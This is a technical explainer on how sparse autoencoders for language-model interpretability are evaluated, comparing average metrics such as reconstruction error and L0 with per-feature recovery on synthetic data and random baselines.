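# Evaluating sparse autoencoder features example by example

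## What a sparse autoencoder does and what its average scores measure

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites an internal activation of a larger network as a sum of a few learned directions. Researchers train SAEs to find out what a language model represents at some point in its computation, hoping that each direction will correspond to one recognisable property of the text. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) traces the method from small transformers in late 2023 to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 in 2024.

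Researchers usually judge an SAE by how closely its sums match the original activations and how few directions it uses, both averaged over a large sample of text. Neither average shows whether a particular direction is used on the inputs where it should be, so an evaluator has to check that on individual inputs.

### Activations and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, this vector has 768 entries. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) normally works on the vectors from one place in one layer, often the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds its output to.

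The individual entries of these vectors are hard to interpret. Shu and colleagues cite a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposes an explanation. Suppose that a feature, meaning a property of the input that the model represents, corresponds to a direction in the activation space rather than to a single neuron. The activation is then the sum of the directions of all features present, each multiplied by its strength. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. A network whose feature directions overlap slightly can therefore represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, because when one feature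 is present, a reading along any overlapping direction also gives a small value. If features are rare, they seldom occur together, so interference stays low.

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a network trained to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. The network ended in a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. When the features were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

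*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to solve by hand, in which two features share one dimension. Each feature independently takes the value 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and the network stores $h = f_1 - f_2$. Reading $f_1$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $f_2$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ gives the right answer unless both features are present and cancel out, which happens with probability $p^2$. This readout explains a share $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance, or 0.95 for $p = 0.05$ and 0.99 for $p = 0.01$. The best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are, because half of the variance of $h$ comes from the other feature. An SAE likewise needs a nonlinear step to separate overlapping features.

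Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that toy networks don't show how far real models behave this way. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) write in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that a faithful, sparse and interpretable decomposition would be useful even if the superposition hypothesis were false.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has $m$ units, or latents, where $m$ is much larger than the dimension $n$ of the activation $x$. It computes

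$$z(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i(x)\, d_i .$$

The encoder, on the left, determines when each latent fires. It multiplies the input activation by the latent's row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, adds a bias, and passes the result through a function $\sigma$ that sets low values to zero. The decoder, on the right, adds each active latent's direction $d_i$, scaled by the latent's activation $z_i$. The $m$ directions form the dictionary, whose width is $m$. Most designs let a latent's encoder row and decoder direction diverge during training, so a latent can fire on one set of inputs and add a direction that corresponds to a different set.

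The usual training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z(x)),$$

where $S$ grows with the activity of the latents and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Without the second term the problem would be trivial. An SAE with $2n$ latents, one for the positive and one for the negative half of each coordinate, could copy every activation exactly and explain nothing. Sparsity is there to push the SAE towards directions that mean something, but no part of the loss refers to meaning. An SAE that finds a cheaper set of directions will use it.

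The main designs differ in how they keep most latents at zero. The original design uses ReLU for $\sigma$ and the L1 norm, the sum of all latent activations, for $S$. This penalises how strongly a latent activates as well as whether it activates. Rajamanoharan and colleagues give the example of a single latent whose correct activation is 1. With $\lambda = 1$ the loss is $(1-z)^2 + z$, which is lowest at $z = 1/2$, so the latent activates at half the correct strength. They call this shrinkage. The L1 design also needs decoder directions of fixed length, since training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making activations smaller and directions longer.

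TopK SAEs need no sparsity penalty because they keep only the $k$ largest latent values on each input and set the rest to zero, as Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) describe in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) instead keep the $Bk$ largest values across a batch of $B$ inputs, so one input may use more latents than another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that a single fixed threshold replaces this batch limit after training, so an input's latents no longer depend on the rest of its batch.

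*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate threshold for each latent. Values below the threshold become zero and values above it pass unchanged. The penalty is the number of active latents. Because that number changes in jumps, it gives no gradient for training the thresholds, so training estimates the gradient from values close to the threshold.

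Matryoshka SAEs change the reconstruction term instead. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) choose nested sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m$ and add up the reconstruction errors from using only the first $m_1$ latents, only the first $m_2$, and so on. The early latents have to reconstruct the input without help from the later ones, which favours general features early in the dictionary and specific ones later. In their experiments on Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model, they combined this loss with BatchTopK.

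### The trade-off curve

Using fewer latents normally makes the reconstruction worse. For example, suppose an activation is made of three perpendicular directions with strengths 3, 2 and 1, and the dictionary contains all three. Three active latents leave no error. With two, the lowest squared error is 1, from dropping the weakest direction. With one, it is $1 + 4 = 5$, compared with 14 when no latents are active. For a fixed dictionary, allowing another latent can never raise the lowest possible error, since its activation could be zero. Trained SAEs do not always find the best combination, but the pattern holds for them too. According to the JumpReLU paper, increasing sparsity typically reduces reconstruction accuracy for a given training method and width.

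An SAE's error also depends on its width. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the error of TopK SAEs on GPT-4 activations as a function of width and $k$, measuring error as a fraction of the error from always predicting the mean. For about a million latents, the formula gives an error of roughly 0.36 at $k = 32$ and 0.28 at $k = 128$. Widening the dictionary sixteenfold at $k = 32$ lowers the error to about 0.30. Two designs can therefore be compared fairly only if they have the same width as well as the same sparsity.

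To compare designs, researchers train several SAEs of each at the same width, varying $\lambda$ or $k$. Each SAE is one point on a plot of accuracy against the average number of active latents, and each design's points form its trade-off curve. A design ranks higher if it has lower error at every level of sparsity. The JumpReLU paper did this with SAEs of about 131,000 latents at three layers of Gemma 2 9B, averaging over 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, and found that JumpReLU matched or beat TopK. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still plots the same kind of curve, at targets of 80 and 160 active latents.

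In *SAEBench*, a suite of eight evaluations, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) observe that this curve has dominated SAE development. They advise training new designs with 20 to 200 active latents per token, alongside comparable baselines, but consider the curve "necessary but not sufficient". Gao and colleagues point out, for example, that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input could reconstruct everything perfectly by giving every possible activation its own latent. This SAE would have the best possible sparsity and reconstruction but reveal no structure.

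### What the averages leave out

The measure of sparsity is mean L0, the average number of active latents per input:

$$\text{mean } L_0 = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\|z(x)\|_0\big] = \sum_{i=1}^{m} P\big(z_i(x) > 0\big).$$

The first form of mean L0 averages the number of active latents over tokens, which hides how much that number varies. In one BatchTopK SAE, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda found some tokens with a single active latent and others with more than 80. Many of the tokens at the low end were markers for the beginning of a text, which carry little information. The second form adds up the firing rates of all latents, which hides which latents fire and how often. A mean L0 of 40 could come from 40 latents that fire on every token, or from 16,000 latents that each fire on one token in 400. TopK fixes the count on every token, but an evaluator still cannot tell from the count whether the right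 latents are active.

For reconstruction, the mean squared error is $\mathbb{E}_x\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$. Its size depends on the scale of the activations, so researchers divide it by the error of always predicting the mean activation $\bar{x}$. The result is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}_x\|x - \bar{x}\|_2^2}.$$

An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means that the SAE does no better than predicting the mean. Many papers report explained variance, which is one minus the FVU. Definitions vary slightly. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) puts the *variance* of the error in the numerator, which ignores any constant offset. An SAE whose reconstructions all miss by the same vector would get a perfect score under that definition, even though its FVU as defined above would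 not be 0.

FVU averages over both tokens and directions. Suppose 1,000 tokens contribute equally to the variance. If an SAE leaves 10.9% of the variance unexplained on every token, its FVU is 0.109. The FVU is also 0.109 if the SAE leaves 10% unexplained on 990 tokens and does no better than the mean on the other ten. *Feature Starvation* reports the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of its measures as well as the means, but even those percentiles would miss ten bad tokens in a thousand. Each direction counts in proportion to its variance. If an SAE drops a direction that carries 1% of the variance, FVU rises by only 0.01, however much the model relies on that direction. Conversely, Shi and colleagues describe an SAE that used 593 latents on the neighbourhood of one high-variance direction that had almost no effect on the model's output beyond the first token.

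Loss recovered measures the effect of the error on the language model itself. The evaluator replaces the activation with its reconstruction while the model runs, and records the cross-entropy loss ($CE$), the model's average error in predicting the next token. The scale runs from the loss with the activation set to zero up to the loss of the untouched model:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{CE_{\text{SAE}} - CE_{\text{original}}}{CE_{\text{zero}} - CE_{\text{original}}}.$$

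If the original loss is 2.0, the loss after zeroing is 12.0 and the loss with the SAE is 2.2, the SAE recovers 98%. This figure overstates the SAE's quality, because zeroing the residual stream ruins the model and makes the denominator very large. Gao and colleagues' SAE with 16 million latents recovered 98.2% on this scale, yet GPT-4 with the SAE in place predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Some papers therefore report only the numerator, called delta LM loss. Others replace the activation with its mean instead of zero, and Shi and colleagues warn that scores from the two baselines are not comparable.

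Errors can cancel when loss recovered is averaged over tokens, because a reconstruction may improve the prediction of one token and worsen that of another. Squared errors cannot cancel this way. Loss recovered also combines errors in different directions into a single number, and it leaves out any error that has no effect on later layers.

FVU and loss recovered depend on the latents only through their sum $\hat{x}$, so two SAEs with identical reconstructions get identical values on both metrics, even if their latents differ.

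### Two dictionaries, ten inputs

A small example shows how much can be wrong with a dictionary that scores perfectly. Features a and b have perpendicular directions $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ of length 1, and b occurs only with a, as "comma" occurs only with "punctuation mark". Of ten inputs, six have a alone, two have both and two have neither. Dictionaries A and B each have two latents, one of which is for $\mathbf{a}$. The other is for $\mathbf{b}$ in dictionary A and for the combined direction $(\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b})/\sqrt{2}$ in dictionary B.

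| Inputs | Features present | Activation | Active latents in A | Active latents in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | a | $\mathbf{a}$ | a | a |
| 7–8 | a and b | $\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}$ | a, b | combined |
| 9–10 | none | $0$ | none | none |

Both dictionaries reconstruct all ten inputs exactly, so both have an FVU of 0 and a loss recovered of 100%. Dictionary A uses $6 \times 1 + 2 \times 2 = 10$ active latents across the ten inputs, a mean L0 of 1.0. Dictionary B uses 8, a mean L0 of 0.8. B also has a lower L1 penalty, at 0.88 per input against 1.0. If each input is limited to one latent, A leaves $\mathbf{b}$ out of inputs 7 and 8, for a mean squared error of 0.2. The variance of the ten activations is 0.32, so A's FVU rises to 0.625, while B's stays at 0. Both now have a mean L0 of 0.8, so B is far ahead on a trade-off plot.

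A ReLU encoder can produce Dictionary B's activations without biases. The encoder row $\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{b}$ gives 1 on inputs with a alone and 0 on all others, and the row $\sqrt{2}\,\mathbf{b}$ gives $\sqrt{2}$ on inputs 7 and 8 and 0 elsewhere. This works only because b never occurs alone. If it did, the combined latent would fire and add a component of $\mathbf{a}$ that was not in the input. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found that SAEs trained on data with this kind of hierarchy learn Dictionary B, which they named feature absorption.

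The trouble with B appears when an evaluator treats its latent for a as a detector and counts where it fires.

| Latent for a | Fires, a present | Silent, a present | Fires, a absent | Silent, a absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary A | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Dictionary B | 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Precision is the share of the inputs on which the latent fires that really have the feature. Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of the inputs with the feature on which the latent fires:

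$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{false alarms}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}.$$

In Dictionary A, the latent for feature a scores 1 on both precision and recall. In Dictionary B, its precision is $6/6 = 1$ and its recall is $6/8 = 0.75$. Someone who looked only at inputs on which this latent fires would find a in all of them and might conclude that the latent tracks a perfectly. To find the two misses, they would have to check all the inputs that contain a. Dictionary B still has the information, since a is present whenever either latent fires, but a user would have to know that the two latents belong together.

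In a language model the gap may be smaller and harder to notice. Karvonen and colleagues describe a latent for words that start with S that fires on 95% of them and misses an arbitrary 5%. The sparsity setting also affects which errors are more likely. Chanin and colleagues found that first-letter latents in Gemma 2 tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with a low L0, and the reverse in SAEs with a high L0.

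Precision and recall are also averages, but each is computed for one latent and one feature, and an evaluator can trace every miss to the input that caused it. Per-example evaluation starts from those inputs. For each one, the evaluator checks whether the right latents are active, whether they have the right strength, and what part of the activation is not reconstructed. Dictionary B completely reconstructs the activation on input 7 but fails to activate its latent for feature a. Strength needs a separate check because a latent with L1 shrinkage can have perfect precision and recall but activate at half the true value.

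All of this requires knowing which inputs contain the feature. That was given in the ten-input example, but the features of a trained language model are mostly unknown. Researchers have therefore first tested SAEs on synthetic data and on models that play board games, where the answers are available.

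## Comparing average scores with features that are known

When the true features are known, an evaluator can check directly whether good averages go with good latents. Researchers have done this mostly with synthetic data, and they have often found that better averages don't mean better latents. SAEs can explain about 70% of the variance while matching fewer than a tenth of the true features, and some designs with worse reconstruction have better latents. It is less clear how far these results apply to language models.

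### The limiting case

An infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input reconstructs every input without explaining any of them. Gao and colleagues note that their method of setting the initial weights already makes this SAE optimal, so it would not need training.

A two-dimensional example shows why a dictionary's low reconstruction error gives no information about the features. If the dictionary has 100 directions spaced 3.6 degrees apart around a circle, every activation lies within 1.8 degrees of one of them. A single latent then leaves at most $\sin^2(1.8^\circ) \approx 0.001$ of the activation's squared length unreconstructed. If the activations are centred on zero, the FVU is at most 0.001 with an L0 of 1, whatever features produced the data.

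Real SAEs are far from this limit. In 768 dimensions, if activations could point anywhere, it would take more than $10^{380}$ directions to leave at most 10% of every activation's squared length unexplained. The argument proves that reconstruction and sparsity cannot define a good dictionary, but only experiments can show how misleading these measures are at practical widths.

### Recovering 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

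Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated their own activations for such an experiment. They drew 3,200 random feature directions $f_i$ of length 1 in a space of 100 dimensions and computed each activation as

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\, c_i\, f_i ,$$

where $b_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is its strength, typically close to 1. In one dataset, every feature had the same probability of 0.00625. The other dataset was long-tailed, like the latent frequencies that researchers see in language models, with probabilities from about one in 16 down to one in 316,000. Both had an average of 20 features per activation. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, which gave them the correct width and sparsity.

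For each true feature, the researchers found the decoder direction with the highest cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Chance alone gives a fairly high value, since the closest of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 to a given feature.

When all features were equally likely to occur, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. On the long-tailed data, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

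The recovery rate counts every feature once, whereas a feature's share of the variance grows with its frequency. In the long-tailed dataset, the most frequent 9% of features account for about 59% of all occurrences, and the most frequent 43% for nearly 99%. An SAE that learned only the common features would therefore explain much of the variance despite a low recovery rate. Frequency does not explain the equal-probability result, where BatchTopK explained two thirds of the variance with directions that were nearly all wrong, because every feature in that dataset contributes the same amount.

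Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on active latents, which reduces the number of alternative solutions that training can find. But even with a perfect dictionary, a TopK SAE would be wrong on most inputs, because the number of features varies and only about 9% of the equal-probability activations contain exactly 20. On the others, an SAE that always uses 20 latents has to omit a feature or activate a latent whose feature is absent.

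Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, found a similar gap with nested features, where one feature occurs only together with another. In 200 training runs, reconstruction was nearly perfect, but no run recovered the full dictionary. The median best cosine was between 0.5 and 0.7, far below the 0.95 that counted as recovery. These SAEs also used about ten times as many latents per input as there were features, so anyone who knew the true number could have detected the problem from the average L0. In theory, the best solution for two nested features merges them, but no run did that either, so what an SAE learns can differ from what its loss function favours.

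### Random baselines on real activations

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so Korznikov and colleagues used a different test for SAEs trained on language models. They trained SAEs in which one part stayed random and compared them with ordinary SAEs on standard metrics. If a metric measures whether an SAE has learned the model's features, the ordinary SAEs should score much better on it.

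The comparison used three baselines. The frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training. The soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move, but its cosine similarity with its starting direction must stay at least 0.8. The frozen encoder keeps the random weights that determine what each latent responds to, and learns only the thresholds and the decoder.

The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160. For the probing metric, the evaluator chooses the latent whose average activation differs most between texts with and without a concept, and uses it to classify new texts. Guessing gives 0.5. For the editing metric, the evaluator replaces latent values for "Paris" with values for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still answer that people there speak French. The score is the average of how often the targeted fact changes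 and how often the others stay the same. These are the results for BatchTopK, averaged over three training runs:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on automated interpretation, which tests whether a short description predicts the texts that activate a latent, and the trained SAE scored 0.90. The paper says its baselines match trained SAEs, but the figures come from different baselines, with the frozen decoder coming close on probing and the soft-frozen decoder on editing. Across two models and three layers, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

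How much a baseline's score means depends on which part of the SAE is frozen at random values. Probing and automated interpretation use only the latents' activations, which come from the encoder, so a frozen decoder affects these scores only indirectly, through training. The frozen encoder is the harder test, and it did worse. Its probing accuracy was 0.138 above guessing, compared with 0.221 for the trained SAE, and only about 30% of its latents had an interpretation score above 0.7. Still, 0.138 is high for random encoder weights. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept.

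The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary feature direction has a chance below $10^{-315}$ of lying within the allowed distance of any starting direction. A latent therefore cannot point straight at a feature, but it can turn a long way towards one. If $w$ is its starting direction and $f$ is a perpendicular feature, the direction $0.8w + 0.6f$ is allowed and has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature. The closest of 73,728 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.09. When the researchers raised the minimum cosine with the starting direction to 0.95, which limits the cosine with a perpendicular feature to 0.31, the editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681 and explained variance fell from 0.785 to 0.691.

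On the other layers, editing scores barely differ. At layer 19 of Gemma, every SAE scored between 0.49 and 0.52, whether trained or not. One baseline on Llama 3 8B explained none of the variance and did no better than chance on probing, but still scored 0.485 on editing, against 0.527 for the trained SAE. An edit with no effect never changes the targeted fact and always preserves the others, so it scores about 0.5. The similar scores at these layers are therefore due to a weakness of the metric and provide little information about the SAEs.

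The baselines show that a probing accuracy of 0.69 or an editing score of 0.73 is not enough evidence that an SAE has learned the model's features. They do not show that trained latents are no better than random ones, or what share of trained latents match real features. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing current evaluation, not SAEs in general. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design and reporting the gap on each metric separately.

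### More realistic synthetic data

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger synthetic test with some of the structure that Korznikov and colleagues left out. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. To generate an activation, the program first selects which features are present, using weak random correlations between them, and then draws a strength for each one. The most common features appear with probability 0.4 and the rarest with probability 0.0005.

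Next, the program applies a hierarchy that covers 10,880 of the features. There are 128 trees, each with three levels below the root, and every feature above the lowest level has four children. A child can be present only if its parent is, as "dog" requires "animal", and at most one child of the same parent can be present. Finally, the program adds up the directions of the remaining features, each multiplied by its strength. An activation contains 34 features on average.

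The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, because the number of features in a language model probably exceeds the width of any SAE. The benchmark scores the decoder and the encoder separately. For the decoder, it pairs latents with features one to one so that the total cosine similarity is as high as possible. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the average over those pairs:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L, N)} \sum_{(i,j)\ \text{paired}} \left|\cos(d_j, f_i)\right| ,$$

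where $L$ is the number of latents and $N$ the number of features. For the encoder, it treats each latent as a detector for the feature closest to its decoder direction and combines precision and recall into the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} .$$

Dictionary B reconstructed its ten inputs exactly with one latent for $\mathbf{a}$ and one for $(\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b})/\sqrt{2}$. The best pairing of latents with features gives cosines of 1 and 0.71, for an MCC of 0.85. The latent for $\mathbf{a}$ has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.75, so its F1 is 0.86. The combined latent is equally close to both features, but its F1 depends on which one it is matched with. It detects $\mathbf{b}$ perfectly, so matching it with $\mathbf{b}$ gives a mean F1 of 0.93. Matching it with $\mathbf{a}$ lowers the mean to 0.63, because it fires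 on only two of the eight inputs that contain $\mathbf{a}$ and has an F1 of 0.4. Shi and colleagues also warn that recovery scores depend on the matching method.

A good decoder score does not guarantee a good encoder score. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes how an SAE can learn the right decoder direction for a feature while the corresponding latent almost never fires for it, because other latents have higher values and take up the $k$ available places. Shi and colleagues report that the decoder and encoder scores are also best at different values of L0.

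Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs at L0 values from 15 to 45. Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents by both MCC and F1, despite poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but poor latents. They have no separate encoder and instead select the decoder direction that best fits the activation, subtract its contribution, and repeat the search on what is left. Each step lowers the reconstruction error or leaves it unchanged, whether or not the selected latent corresponds to a feature that is present.

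The researchers varied the number of dimensions, which changes how much the feature directions overlap, to find out where the extra reconstruction came from. As overlap increased, the other designs explained less of the variance, but Matching Pursuit explained more, even though its MCC and F1 fell. It was using accidental overlaps between features to lower the error. An evaluator who saw only the trade-off curve would have preferred it to every other design.

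The best SAEs reached an F1 of only about 0.88. Logistic regression, a simple classifier trained with the correct labels, reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features using the same activations. A linear detector could therefore extract information that the SAEs, which are trained without labels, missed. As with the first-letter latents in Gemma 2, raising L0 improved recall and lowered precision, and no value of L0 brought F1 close to 1.

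Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on this benchmark, and the designs ranked differently. They measured recovery as the average cosine between a feature and its closest latent.

| Design | Explained variance, $k=20$ | Recovery, $k=20$ | Explained variance, $k=100$ | Recovery, $k=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
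| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

Matryoshka comes last here. One possible reason is that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso modified the training loss to reduce the number of latents that never fire, a problem that hurt their Matryoshka SAEs at low L0. The recovery measures and L0 values also differ. Neither result settles which design is best.

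Explained variance ranks the eight SAEs by recovery with only one of the 28 pairs in the wrong order, although Korznikov and colleagues present these figures as further evidence against reconstruction. The absolute values are still misleading, since an explained variance of 0.89 goes with an average cosine of about 0.5. For SAEs trained in similar ways, better reconstruction may indicate better latents, but Matching Pursuit shows that this can fail for a design that searches differently. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same synthetic data to check other benchmark scores.

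### Why too few active latents produce mixed features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that there is a correct L0, whereas the trade-off curve treats sparsity as a free choice. They argue that an SAE below the correct L0 gets a lower error by mixing features than by separating them.

Their simplest case has two perpendicular features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, each with a strength of 1, and an SAE with two latents, only one of which can be active on each input. Suppose 40% of inputs contain $f_1$ alone, 40% contain both and 20% contain $f_2$ alone, so the average input contains 1.4 features. (The original example has no inputs with $f_2$ alone, but adding them changes neither error below.) The correct dictionary has one latent for each feature. The mixed dictionary keeps $f_2$ as its second latent, but its first points along $0.6f_1 + 0.4f_2$, scaled to length 1. Each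 SAE reconstructs an input by projecting it onto the active latent.

| Input | Share | Correct dictionary | Squared error | Mixed dictionary | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 40% | $f_1$ | 0 | $0.69f_1 + 0.46f_2$ | 0.308 |
| $f_1 + f_2$ | 40% | $f_1$ | 1 | $1.15f_1 + 0.77f_2$ | 0.077 |
| $f_2$ | 20% | $f_2$ | 0 | $f_2$ | 0 |
| Average | | | 0.400 | | 0.154 |

The mixed dictionary has less than half the error at the same sparsity. It does worse on inputs with $f_1$ alone, where it adds almost half a unit of an absent feature, but it gains more on inputs with both features. Its first latent fires exactly when $f_1$ is present, so the latent's precision and recall are both 1. The latent's cosine with $f_1$ is 0.83, which would pass a threshold of 0.8. The mistake is obvious only in the reconstruction of inputs with $f_1$ alone.

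Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a more general version for SAEs without biases. Suppose that latent $i$ is active on an input that also contains feature $j$, but the limit on active latents keeps latent $j$ inactive. Tilting latent $i$ towards $f_j$ by a small $\varepsilon$ reduces the squared error on that input by about $2\varepsilon\, m_i m_j$, where $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the features' strengths. The error it adds on other inputs grows only with $\varepsilon^2$. A small enough tilt therefore lowers the average error, so training moves away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there.

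An experiment with five features and a true L0 of 2 confirmed this. One feature was positively correlated with the other four. An SAE that started from the correct dictionary but had an L0 of 1.8 learned latents for those four features that each contained part of the first. When the correlations were negative, the latents contained a negative part of it, and when there was no correlation, the features didn't mix. The proof would predict some mixing even without correlation, but these SAEs had biases, which can probably absorb a feature's average contribution.

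In a larger test with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE with the correct L0 learned all the features. At an L0 of 5, every latent was mixed. This SAE's mean squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary at the same L0, so the correct dictionary would rank lower on a trade-off plot. An L0 of 18 also caused mixing, but many latents remained correct. Errors from a low L0 are also harder to undo. SAEs that started at an L0 of 20 and were gradually lowered to 11 during training still learned the right features, while those that started at 2 kept many wrong ones.

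A dictionary with too few latents has a similar problem, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso named feature hedging in 2025. Features without their own latent are partly mixed into the latents of correlated features. When an SAE had only 25 latents for the 50 features, the best L0 was about 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most common features were present on average. Some mixing remained even at that L0, so a correct L0 cannot fully compensate for having too few latents.

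To find the right L0 without knowing the features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the average absolute cosine between all pairs of decoder directions:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{m}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \left|\cos(d_i, d_j)\right| .$$

If two latents for perpendicular features both contain a component of 0.3 along a third feature, their cosine is $0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09$ instead of 0. Widespread mixing therefore raises the average. The evaluator trains SAEs at a range of L0 values and looks for the lowest $c_{\text{dec}}$. In the test with 50 features, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

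On language models the minimum is less distinct. For one layer of Gemma 2 2B, the curve was nearly flat over a wide range. For both Gemma and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply below an L0 of about 200, and SAEs near that point also did best on more than 100 probing tasks. Most publicly available SAEs have an L0 below 100, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider too low. The probing results support this only indirectly, because random baselines also do well on probing. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using $c_{\text{dec}}$ alongside other tests, mainly to rule out L0s that are clearly too low. There may also be no single correct L0, because in Gemma an L0 of 750 seemed too high for some latents and too low for others.

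### From synthetic data to language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe SynthSAEBench as a best case, because an SAE that fails on data whose features are linear by construction is unlikely to work on a real model. This reasoning holds only if the synthetic data is no harder than real activations in any other respect, which is doubtful for the test with 3,200 features.

The two datasets differ in how much their features overlap. In SynthSAEBench, a feature's cosine similarity with its closest neighbour averages about 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about as much in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. In Korznikov and colleagues' data, the average is about 0.36. They chose 32 features per dimension to match the relative width of real SAEs, but overlap depends far more on the number of dimensions than on this ratio. With the same ratio in Gemma's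 2,304 dimensions, the average would be about 0.09. Some of the failures may therefore come from stronger interference than in real models, although TopK's 99.9% shows that recovery was possible.

In other respects, real activations are probably harder. Some concepts, such as the days of the week, form a circle in activation space, so no single direction is correct and cosine similarity cannot measure recovery. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, how strongly they are correlated or how deep their hierarchies are, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had to choose these settings. They acknowledge that real networks may have properties that no one has thought to model.

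SynthSAEBench reproduces several patterns from language models, including that Matryoshka SAEs do well on SAEBench and Matching Pursuit SAEs do poorly. This supports the comparison, but researchers already knew these patterns, and correctly predicting a new one would be stronger evidence. TopK's lead in the simpler test might have been such a prediction. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the lead does not transfer, because frozen TopK baselines also scored close to trained TopK SAEs on Gemma. But by their own argument, those metrics cannot show whether an SAE has recovered the features, so it remains unclear whether the lead transfers.

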